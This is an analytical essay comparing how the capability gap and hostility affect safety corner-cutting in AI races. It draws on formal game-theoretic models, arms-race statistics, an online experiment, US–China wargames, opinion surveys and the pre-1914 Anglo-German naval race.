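Most formal models of AI races are about whether competitors take precautions before they deploy a system. Each competitor chooses between speed and safety, and modellers work out how that choice changes with the capability gap and with hostility. The numbers in these models are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how large either effect is in practice. The models are more useful for showing how one cause changes the effect of the other.

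### A model in which gap and enmity matter equally

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

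Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard gains nothing by undercutting the leader when

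s − Δ = s(1 − e)

which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than this, the laggard would undercut it and win. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so s stays at 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Either halving enmity or doubling the gap raises safety to 0.8. Equal proportional changes in the two causes therefore have equal effects on safety in this model, until safety reaches its maximum. Which cause is stronger in practice depends on how much each varies.

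Enmity probably varies more than the capability gap does across pairs of countries, from close to zero between Britain and France to very high between the United States and North Korea. Within a single rivalry, the gap may change faster than enmity. If a lead shrank by three-quarters in a few years while enmity rose by half, the smaller gap alone would reduce safety by three-quarters, while the greater enmity alone would reduce it by a third.

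The e in the formula is the laggard's enmity. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, because the leader wants to win anyway and takes as many precautions as the laggard lets it. A leader that considers itself harmless may therefore still have to cut precautions if the laggard dreads its victory.

The formula implies, implausibly, that two teams exactly equal in capability will take no precautions, even if enmity is only 0.01. This happens because the smallest cut in safety is enough to decide the winner.

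The formula also applies only when the teams know how large the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues considered teams that each know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. In their model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, so the average gap between two teams is a third of the maximum. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, starting from a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 1.

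| What each team knows | Starting point | Enmity halved | Average gap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The two causes no longer have equal effects when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x and enmity e chooses safety of x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety by only a third, while doubling capability doubles it. An AI race between states is probably closer to this case than to the one in which every team knows the gap.

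Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, partly because it narrows the gap between the best team and the second best. Going from two teams to five cuts the average gap from a third of the maximum to a sixth.

### When catching up makes a race safer

In the model above, a narrower gap never makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, mainly because the competitors in their model can wait and learn. These competitors are two states trying to deploy a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level.

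In every period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

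In one of their examples, deploying the most powerful version a state has carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and deploying the version one level below carries a 1 per cent risk. Suppose the weakest version has a 13 per cent chance of ending the race each time a state tries it, through either victory or disaster. For a state at level 1, the weakest version is also the most powerful it has, so the chance of disaster is 11 per cent and the chance of victory is 2 per cent. For a state at level 2, it is one level below the most powerful, so the chances are 1 per cent for disaster and 12 per cent for victory.

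If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. Deploying the weak version gives a state a 13 per cent chance of avoiding that loss and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.13 × e/2 is more than 0.01, which is true when e is above about 0.15.

A laggard at level 1 needs a much stronger reason to deploy because it faces an 11 per cent chance of disaster. It should deploy only if it expects to lose more than about 0.85 by waiting. The leader will probably win if the laggard waits, so the laggard's expected loss reaches that threshold when enmity is about 0.86.

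The next table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. It uses the same numbers, with a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period.

| Enmity | Tied at level 2 | Leader at level 2, laggard at level 1 | Who deploys before mastering the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | Nobody |
| 0.16 | 7.2% | 3.6% | Both when tied, neither while there is a gap |
| 0.50 | 7.24% | 7.21% | Both when tied, only the leader while there is a gap |
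| 0.90 | 7.2% | 44% | Both in either case |

If the laggard catches up, the race becomes more dangerous at moderate enmity, because a laggard that would have waited now deploys. The race becomes safer at high enmity, because the laggard would have deployed anyway and, once level, can use the same version with a much lower risk of disaster.

In this model, a wider gap can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity, while higher enmity either raises the risk or has no effect. With the numbers above, a tie is at most about 4 points more dangerous than a gap, but at high enmity a gap is 37 points more dangerous than a tie. Other numbers would change the size of these differences.

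The laggard must also have a realistic chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in an experiment, where falling behind made people more likely to make unsafe choices.

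The two models also differ on who cuts corners on safety. In the model by Armstrong's group, the laggard never wins when capabilities are public, so the danger comes from the leader, which reduces its safety to stay ahead. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, most of the danger at high enmity comes from a laggard that deploys something it does not understand, which an observer who saw only the leader's safety record could miss.

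Enmity also affects whether safer technology makes a disaster less likely. In another of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's examples, enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and both use the weaker version if they become tied. A technical advance that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could make a disaster more likely, because both states would then deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Very hostile states are often willing to deploy that version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

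The model has only three knowledge levels, so it compares a gap with a tie but does not show what size of gap is most dangerous. The results about whether the effect is positive or negative also hold only under certain conditions, such as a low risk of disaster from the weaker version. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found similar patterns with more than two competitors, and also when even the highest knowledge level carried some risk.

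### Luck and secrecy

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model from Armstrong's group. The competitor with the highest score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. With a lead of 0.1 in score, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 62 per cent if it is 5, and 88 per cent if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the result approaches the original formula, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e.

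More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When decisiveness is close to zero, both states take full precautions no matter how small the gap between them or how hostile they are. The gap and enmity therefore matter less when progress depends mostly on luck. In AI, a widespread belief that more computing power reliably produces better models would make the race more decisive and strengthen both effects.

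Emery-Xu's group illustrates this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better. The American government then greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test despite an earlier fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but by then the United States had also entered the war and its enmity towards Germany had risen, so the case does not isolate the effect of decisiveness.

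Rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that discovers it is far ahead can take more precautions, while two states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When each state knows only its own capability, the gap has no direct effect on behaviour, so a laggard could catch up in secret without changing the leader's precautions.

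The original model counts only the winner's precautions, but in practice the losing state may also run dangerous tests before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. It also makes enmity more damaging. When neither state knows its capability and both states' tests are equally dangerous, their formula multiplies the level of safety by 1 − e/2, where e is enmity. This reduces safety by 45 per cent if enmity is 0.9 and by 10 per cent if it is 0.2.

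They also point out that enmity can be high for two reasons. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may give the winner so much power that losing even to a less hostile state would be dangerous. A race to build a new fighter jet would probably cause little corner-cutting even between bitter rivals, because losing it would do little harm. So when any of these models shows that enmity increases danger, part of the effect may come from how much power the technology gives the winner, and reconciliation between the two states would not remove that part.

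### When only the leader wants to pause

The gap can push the leader and the laggard in opposite directions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. It also includes a winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, which is similar to enmity because it reflects both hostility and the power that winning brings.

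A state prefers to pause if losing control would be bad enough. The table shows how bad it must be when the other state also pauses and technological uncertainty is moderate. A zero means that the state would pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

| | Winner's advantage of 1 | Winner's advantage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two level rivals | 0.76 | 0 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
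| Laggard, behind by 0.2 | 1.57 | 0.29 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win without racing. It makes the laggard less willing, because a pause would leave it in second place. Both states are more willing to pause when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

Suppose losing control is 1.2 times as bad as winning is good, and the winner's advantage is 1. Two evenly matched rivals are then in a trust dilemma. If one moves ahead by 0.2, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. Halving the winner's advantage would lead both to pause, so in this example reducing the stakes works better than widening the gap.

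Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once and agree about how bad losing control would be. The model also has no third option, such as continuing to develop AI with more precautions, which a leader might well prefer to a complete pause.

### Racing and pacing between firms

Competitors that can watch and respond to each other may be able to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the model of two AI firms in which safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Their main result concerns two possible patterns, one where both firms always race and one where they sometimes pace themselves.

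In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader races until its AI is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either its rival or safety knowledge catches up. This pause lets the follower close the gap. Depending on the circumstances, the chosen distance may be zero, or the leader may never stop. If the firms are level and no further ahead than safety knowledge allows, they advance together at the pace of safety work.

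Whether the firms can sustain pacing, permanent racing or either one depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose safety knowledge advances half as fast as an AI firm at full effort. Suppose also that a year of full effort raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.6, a year of its rival's full effort lowers them at a rate of 0.4, and getting ahead of safety knowledge carries a constant annual hazard. When that hazard is below 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.1 and 0.3, both patterns are possible, and the firms may race simply because each expects the other to. Above 0.3, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

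The closest thing to enmity in this model is the harm that a rival's progress does. Raising this harm from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the first threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 and does not affect the second. More harm therefore makes pacing possible in more cases, the opposite of enmity's effect in the earlier models. Each firm has more to lose if its rival starts racing, so it has more reason not to provoke that rival. Two hostile governments might be able to restrain each other in the same way, but only if each could see what the other was doing. The comparison with hostility is imperfect, because a firm that loses customers to a rival does not necessarily want the rival to fail.

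Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm can delay deploying a model while it develops it, it can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, an annual hazard of 0.11 allows pacing only if this delay is at most about three months. The limit rises to about 15 months at a hazard of 0.15 and nearly three years at 0.20. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

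*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a related case in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain, even though each would have stopped if it could have seen the other stop.

They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. This suspicion resembles one part of hostility, expecting the worst from a rival, and it can make racing rational even for a firm that does not mind its rival's success.

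Faster monitoring makes stopping safer, but it also reduces what a side loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make immediate stopping impossible, and a larger one can make it possible again.

Both papers model profit-seeking firms rather than states, and these firms count a disaster only as the loss of their own future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason than these firms to move slowly. But it might have more to hide, and it could not rely on customers to test its rival's secret military systems.

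### What the models leave out

Most of these models show how much risk competitors take but reveal little about how much they spend. Armstrong's group lets teams choose their precautions but fixes their capability. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, knowledge advances at a fixed rate and research costs nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget. A finding from one of these models that a wide gap is dangerous is therefore compatible with patent-race theory's finding that laggards invest less when far behind.

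Some models of firms do include speed or resources. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms choose how fast to develop. In Gan's model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on market size.

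The models of races between states also treat enmity as a fixed input, so neither racing nor a change in the gap can make the states more hostile. This limits their use for judging which cause is stronger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is 0.5 and the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.4. If the smaller gap also frightens both sides and raises enmity to 0.8, safety drops further, to 0.25. A researcher might attribute the first drop to the gap and the second to hostility, although the narrowing gap caused both.

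Armstrong's group also assumes that every team has the same enmity, and that it is no higher than 1. A team with enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Such hostility may be rare among governments, but a leader who expected to be executed after a defeat could come close to it. If that leader's team were behind, fear of a shared disaster would do little to restrain it.

These models reduce capability to a single number, so one competitor is always ahead unless they are exactly level. If one state leads in AI models and the other in chips, each may see itself as the laggard. Two very hostile states might then both take the gambles that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect only from the laggard.

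## What statistical studies and experiments have found

Only evidence about real choices can show how much the capability gap and hostility matter in practice. Political scientists have looked for it in almost two centuries of military spending. Other researchers have run wargames, surveyed the public and watched volunteers compete in imaginary AI races.

### Telling an arms race from a build-up

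Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou distinguish an arms race from a mutual military build-up, in which two countries expand their forces at the same time for whatever reason. A build-up is a race only if the countries are competing with each other. Spending figures can show a build-up but not the motives behind it. For example, two neighbours may both buy new aircraft only because aircraft have improved.

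One way to find mutual military build-ups is to multiply two countries' growth rates in military spending. If both raise spending by 20 per cent, the product is 400. If one raises it by 39 per cent and the other by 1 per cent, the product is only 39. The measure helps identify countries that are expanding together, but it doesn't distinguish rivals from allies preparing to fight a common enemy.

Researchers first used statistical measures of arms races to ask whether these races lead to war. According to figures published in 1979, 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. All 99 cases were disputes, so the figures leave out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting a dispute.

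Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races independently of disputes. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Since underlying hostility might cause both races and wars, they also used a model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate processes, and again found no sign that races deter conflict.

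This research is about the effects of arms races, but it also complicates the study of their causes. If racing leads to disputes, countries that race are more likely to be classed as rivals when rivalry is measured by counting disputes. A correlation between rivalry and racing would then partly reflect hostility that the race had created. However, Nioutsikos and colleagues review some research finding that build-ups do not cause rivalries, although the two sometimes occur together.

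### What makes a race more likely

In *The Behavioral Consequences of Territorial Competition* (2009), Toby Rider, who worked on the 2005 study, examined whether states respond differently to a threat when territory is at stake. Rider found that territorial competition makes military build-ups more likely. This supports the hostility explanation, but what rivals are quarrelling about seems to matter as well as how much they dislike each other.

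*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* questions whether fear of a rival is enough to explain arms races. Because these races are expensive, two states should prefer to settle their disagreement before starting one. They may still race because they are uncertain about each other and arming reveals information. In the paper's statistical tests, races were most likely when the stakes and the uncertainty were both high, as in territorial rivalries or when a leader had recently taken office.

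The capability gap does not easily explain the finding about new leaders, because a change of leader does not in itself change a country's military capability. Hostility might explain it if new leaders tend to be more aggressive. But a new leader may be no more hostile than the last one, just harder for other governments to predict. That would fit the security dilemma better than either the capability gap or hostility.

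Other researchers have studied military spending without trying to identify arms races. *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, by Caruso and Xiang, describes a study by Goldsmith (2003) that covered all states from 1886 to 1989 and accounted for many domestic and international influences. Goldsmith found that enduring rivalry raised defence spending. Because the data include states without rivals, the study is better evidence about the effect of hostility than a study of rivals alone.

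Higher spending alone does not show that countries are racing. A country with a long-standing enemy may keep a large army for decades without reacting to what the enemy buys. In Richardson's terms, Goldsmith's result could come from grievance, which raises the level of arms, rather than from reaction, which can make a race escalate uncontrollably.

Caruso and Xiang added stalemate in war to Goldsmith's analysis and found that it also raised military spending. They think states arm more heavily to avoid a stalemate because it would destroy much of what they are fighting over. Spending might also rise because a war without a winner leaves the original quarrel unresolved. Their review also describes several studies in which democracies spent less on their armed forces than other states, so hostility is not the only influence on spending.

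### What a sample of rivals leaves out

Gibler and colleagues studied only strategic rivals. This sample is suitable for testing whether racing leads to war, but it cannot show whether hostility causes racing, because every pair of states in it is hostile. The sample could also make the capability gap look more important than it is.

The invented figures below give the chance that two states start an arms race in a given decade. The last two rows describe different possible worlds.

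| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 30% | 10% |
| Friends, if racing requires hostility | 1% | 1% |
| Friends, if only the gap matters | 30% | 10% |

A researcher who had data only on rivals would see the first row and conclude that a narrow gap triples the risk of a race. That would be true of rivals in both worlds, but the researcher could not tell whether closely matched friends race too, which is the main way the two explanations differ. If the data instead covered only closely matched states, hostility might appear to explain everything.

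Separating the two causes would require data on pairs of states, including closely matched friends and unequal enemies, and a test of whether the effect of the capability gap changes with hostility. Goldsmith's data are broad enough, but they describe individual countries, so they do not directly show how far each one was ahead of or behind a particular rival. Closely matched friends are also fairly rare, and many are allies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of the alliance.

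The choice of spending measure can also affect the result. In the simplest version of Caruso and Xiang's model, two states compete for whatever remains after both have paid for their arms, and each spends a quarter of their combined resources. If one state has 120 and the other has 80, both spend 50. Someone comparing these amounts would conclude that the gap had no effect. But the weaker state spends 62.5 per cent of its resources and the stronger one 42 per cent, and someone comparing those shares might call the difference catch-up pressure.

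Susan Sample's research, which Nioutsikos and colleagues review, offers some indirect evidence about wide capability gaps. She found that arms races between a major power and a minor one were unlikely to be associated with war. Wide gaps may make races less dangerous, but they may also make war less likely for reasons unrelated to racing. Among major powers, she found an association between arms races and war only before 1945. If nuclear weapons explain that change, the older data may be a poor guide to rivalry between the United States and China.

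### Why long rivalries do not explain the timing of races

Rivalries can last for generations, while arms build-ups come and go. Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that this weakens the case for rivalry as the motive for arms races, because a constant rivalry cannot explain why a race starts in one year and not another. A changing capability gap could explain the timing, but so could a new leader, a crisis or a rise in hostility too small to change how researchers classify the relationship.

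Researchers studying the same two countries can disagree about whether an arms race happened. For Greece and Turkey, some found a build-up from 1975 to 1978 that might have been a race. Others found no mutual build-up at any time in the two countries' history. Economists who fitted Richardson-type models found signs of a race from 1960 to the mid-1980s, with Greece reacting to Turkish spending.

Nioutsikos and colleagues try to improve on this by working out how fast each country's spending normally grew in each period of the relationship, then looking for times when both countries exceeded their normal rates. If spending normally grew by 2 per cent a year in a calm period and 6 per cent in a hostile one, a 5 per cent rise by both countries would count as a build-up only in the calm period.

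This method should help researchers find what triggers a build-up within a rivalry. But it removes any effect that hostility has on normal spending, so it would be a poor way to test whether hostile periods produce more arms overall.

Statistics alone probably cannot reveal motives. Spending data from before the First World War might show that Greece ordered battleships in response to Ottoman orders, but not that Greek leaders considered attacking before the Ottoman ships arrived. This gap matters for power-transition theory, in which the main question about an arms race is often whether it gives a state a reason to fight sooner.

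### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what varies. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did.

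Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each additional round. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players shared if they were level. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

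The maximum risk should have made a large difference. In a nine-round race that ends in a tie, two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, but found almost no difference. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its players made unsafe choices more often than those in either of the other groups.

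The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. The estimated coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. For a player who had just made a safe choice and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of making an unsafe one, an unsafe choice by the opponent would raise that chance to about 65 per cent.

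Some of this may not be imitation, because some pairs may have been less careful than others from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the coefficient fell to 0.28, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.057). But one player's example in the first round could have made a pair careless.

### Whether falling behind made players less safe

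The evidence about position is weaker. After both players had made a safe choice, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in an analysis that controlled for each player's first move (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that control, the effect was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

The effect of position also depended on the players' previous choices. The estimates in the first of these analyses imply that a larger lead made an unsafe choice slightly more likely if the player's own last choice had also been unsafe. In a simpler analysis that assumed position had the same effect in every situation, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, though this result was not significant either. The association may arise partly because unsafe choices move players forward faster, so people who often make them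 tend to be in the lead.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence of catch-up pressure when both players have been careful, but it does not show that laggards are generally less safe than leaders. A better test would give one player a head start at random, so that who was ahead did not depend on earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments on other contests that give the catch-up argument more support, in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win.

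The effects of imitation and of a player's position in the race are also hard to separate, because an opponent's unsafe move both sets an example and gains the opponent half a step on anyone who has just played safe. A player who responds with an unsafe move may be copying the opponent, punishing it or trying to catch up.

Fernández Domingos and Han interpreted the results using a model of a population in which people tend to copy strategies that have earned more. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the most successful strategy was always to be unsafe. At 60 per cent, it was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent, it was to start safe and then copy. This suggests that copying an opponent can sustain either safe or unsafe behaviour, depending on how a race begins. But the version of the model that best fitted the experiment included a lot of random behaviour, so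 these strategies explain only part of what people did.

The experiment did not test the effect of hostility. All the players were strangers acting as companies, and none had a reason to fear what the winner would do. The results show that people with no quarrel will often take risks to win, as firms in patent races do. The experiment cannot establish whether competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a competitor and an unsafe choice also paid more immediately.

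An accident in the game also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both competitors. A useful follow-up would have accidents harm both players and vary how much each loses when the other wins.

### Wargames between the United States and China

Wargames include the national rivalry that this experiment left out. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, as they try to develop AI that could transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the observations of three people who had run 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

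Races usually developed between the companies, which often told governments they were emphasising safety while giving it low priority internally. As a game went on, the companies usually sided with their own governments, forming American and Chinese blocs. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. A bloc that seemed to be losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

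This last pattern resembles the argument that a laggard may not give up if it fears domination. It also suggests that a race can begin as commercial competition and later become a conflict between states. Players also responded to competition by stealing models or research secrets in nearly every game.

Players found it hard to agree to slow down. Even when they did, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that protects the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states, and became more willing to accept that China might win if such an agreement were in place. In terms of the formal models, such an agreement lowers enmity by making defeat less harmful, even if the two sides still dislike each other.

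The games are weak evidence about why races begin, because their designers created them to resemble a race and partly to make players aware of the dangers of AI. The players also knew they were representing the United States and China, and may have acted out the rivalry they expected. The evidence consists of organisers' recollections, and there was no comparison group. A comparison with games between, say, the United States and Britain would show how much of the behaviour depended on hostility.

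### Surveys that change the message or the rival

Survey experiments can make this kind of comparison by giving different people different information. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three messages. One called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity.

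The message about staying ahead had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China. The warning about war caused a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The message about common humanity did not have this effect, although it mentioned the same danger.

The one clear result out of six could be a false positive. If none of the effects were real, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The survey also cannot show whether talk of a race makes people more willing to race, because even those who received no message had read that a race was beginning.

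In a separate part of the survey, respondents rated either American or Chinese AI research. About 46 per cent rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research, although the United States was ahead by most measures at the time. Public pressure to catch up could therefore arise in a country that is leading.

These experiments did not replace China with a friendly country or vary the size of its lead. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) came closer to the question of how hostility and capability gaps matter. It tested the idea that differences in power make groups feel threatened against the idea that a shared identity can make them feel less threatened. Both ideas could be true, since people might fear a stronger group only if they do not identify with it. Even people who feel threatened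 may prefer negotiation to an arms race.

Russian elites surveyed in 2020 were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threatening if they felt that Russia's power was rising, so a sense of weakness does not always go with a greater sense of threat. If growing strength makes leaders more fearful, they may feel less safe as their state catches up with a rival.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. But only 22 per cent of the adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in June said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Many Americans seem to value both leadership and safety, so their answers may depend on whether a pollster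 makes them choose.

### From individuals to governments

A player in an online race spends at most two minutes on each decision and risks a small payment, while a government has months to consult experts and may be risking a war. Consultation could make a government less impulsive, but it also gives companies and ministries time to press for what they want. Governments also expect to deal with each other for decades, whereas the players had no future relationship to protect.

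Individuals still matter, because presidents and company heads make some of the most important decisions themselves. Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders rely on personal impressions of an adversary, so experiments on individuals are more relevant to leaders than to intelligence agencies. But leaders have spent their careers competing for power, and their willingness to take risks may differ greatly from that of online volunteers.

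The wargames are more realistic in some ways, since players negotiate in teams and can deceive each other. But they may exaggerate the use of force because nobody dies when a player orders an attack. They are probably more useful for finding options that planners had overlooked, such as sabotage by a losing side, than for estimating how often governments would choose them.

Imitation seems most likely to carry over from experiments to AI companies when the behaviour is easy to see, such as an early product launch. Players in the experiment could see whether their opponent had just been safe or unsafe, but a company usually has to guess which tests a competitor has skipped. If it assumes the worst, it may cut its own testing even when the competitor has been careful.

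## What past arms races suggest

Past arms races show how governments behave under the pressure of a possible war with a rival, which experiments can only imitate. But there have been few arms races, and no two differ only in the capability gap or only in hostility. Comparisons within one country's experience are more useful. Sometimes a state treated two rivals of similar strength differently, and sometimes the gap between two states changed while their hostility stayed much the same.

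### Britain and Germany, 1898–1912

Germany started its naval build-up far behind Britain. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Germany aimed under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 to have two capital ships (the largest and most heavily armed warships) for every three of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, thought such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. Britain's lead did not deter him because his plan did not require overtaking it.

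Britain reacted slowly to Germany's naval buildup. Until after 1906, its planners worried more about France and Russia. By 1908, Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet, Britain had settled its colonial disputes with both countries, and Germany had raised its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. Germany stood out both because its naval capability had grown and because Britain's older rivals had become friends or lost their ships. France still had a large navy, but it mattered less to Britain partly because the two countries had settled their disputes.

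Britain also narrowed the gap itself. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns when a typical battleship had four, and which could steam reliably at almost 21 knots. This made every older battleship second-rate. The National Interest's *Dreadnought* says that Britain's lead fell from 25 first-class battleships to one ship in the newest class. This exaggerates the loss, since the older ships could still fight and British shipyards were very fast. They built HMS Dreadnought in less than a year, while the first comparable American ships took more than three.

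*Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016) notes that contemporaries and historians have criticised Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, for throwing away Britain's advantage by building the ship. But Fisher knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships. If Britain had waited, it would have kept its lead only until another navy made the British fleet obsolete. A leader whose advantage lies in existing equipment may have to give up part of that advantage to stay ahead.

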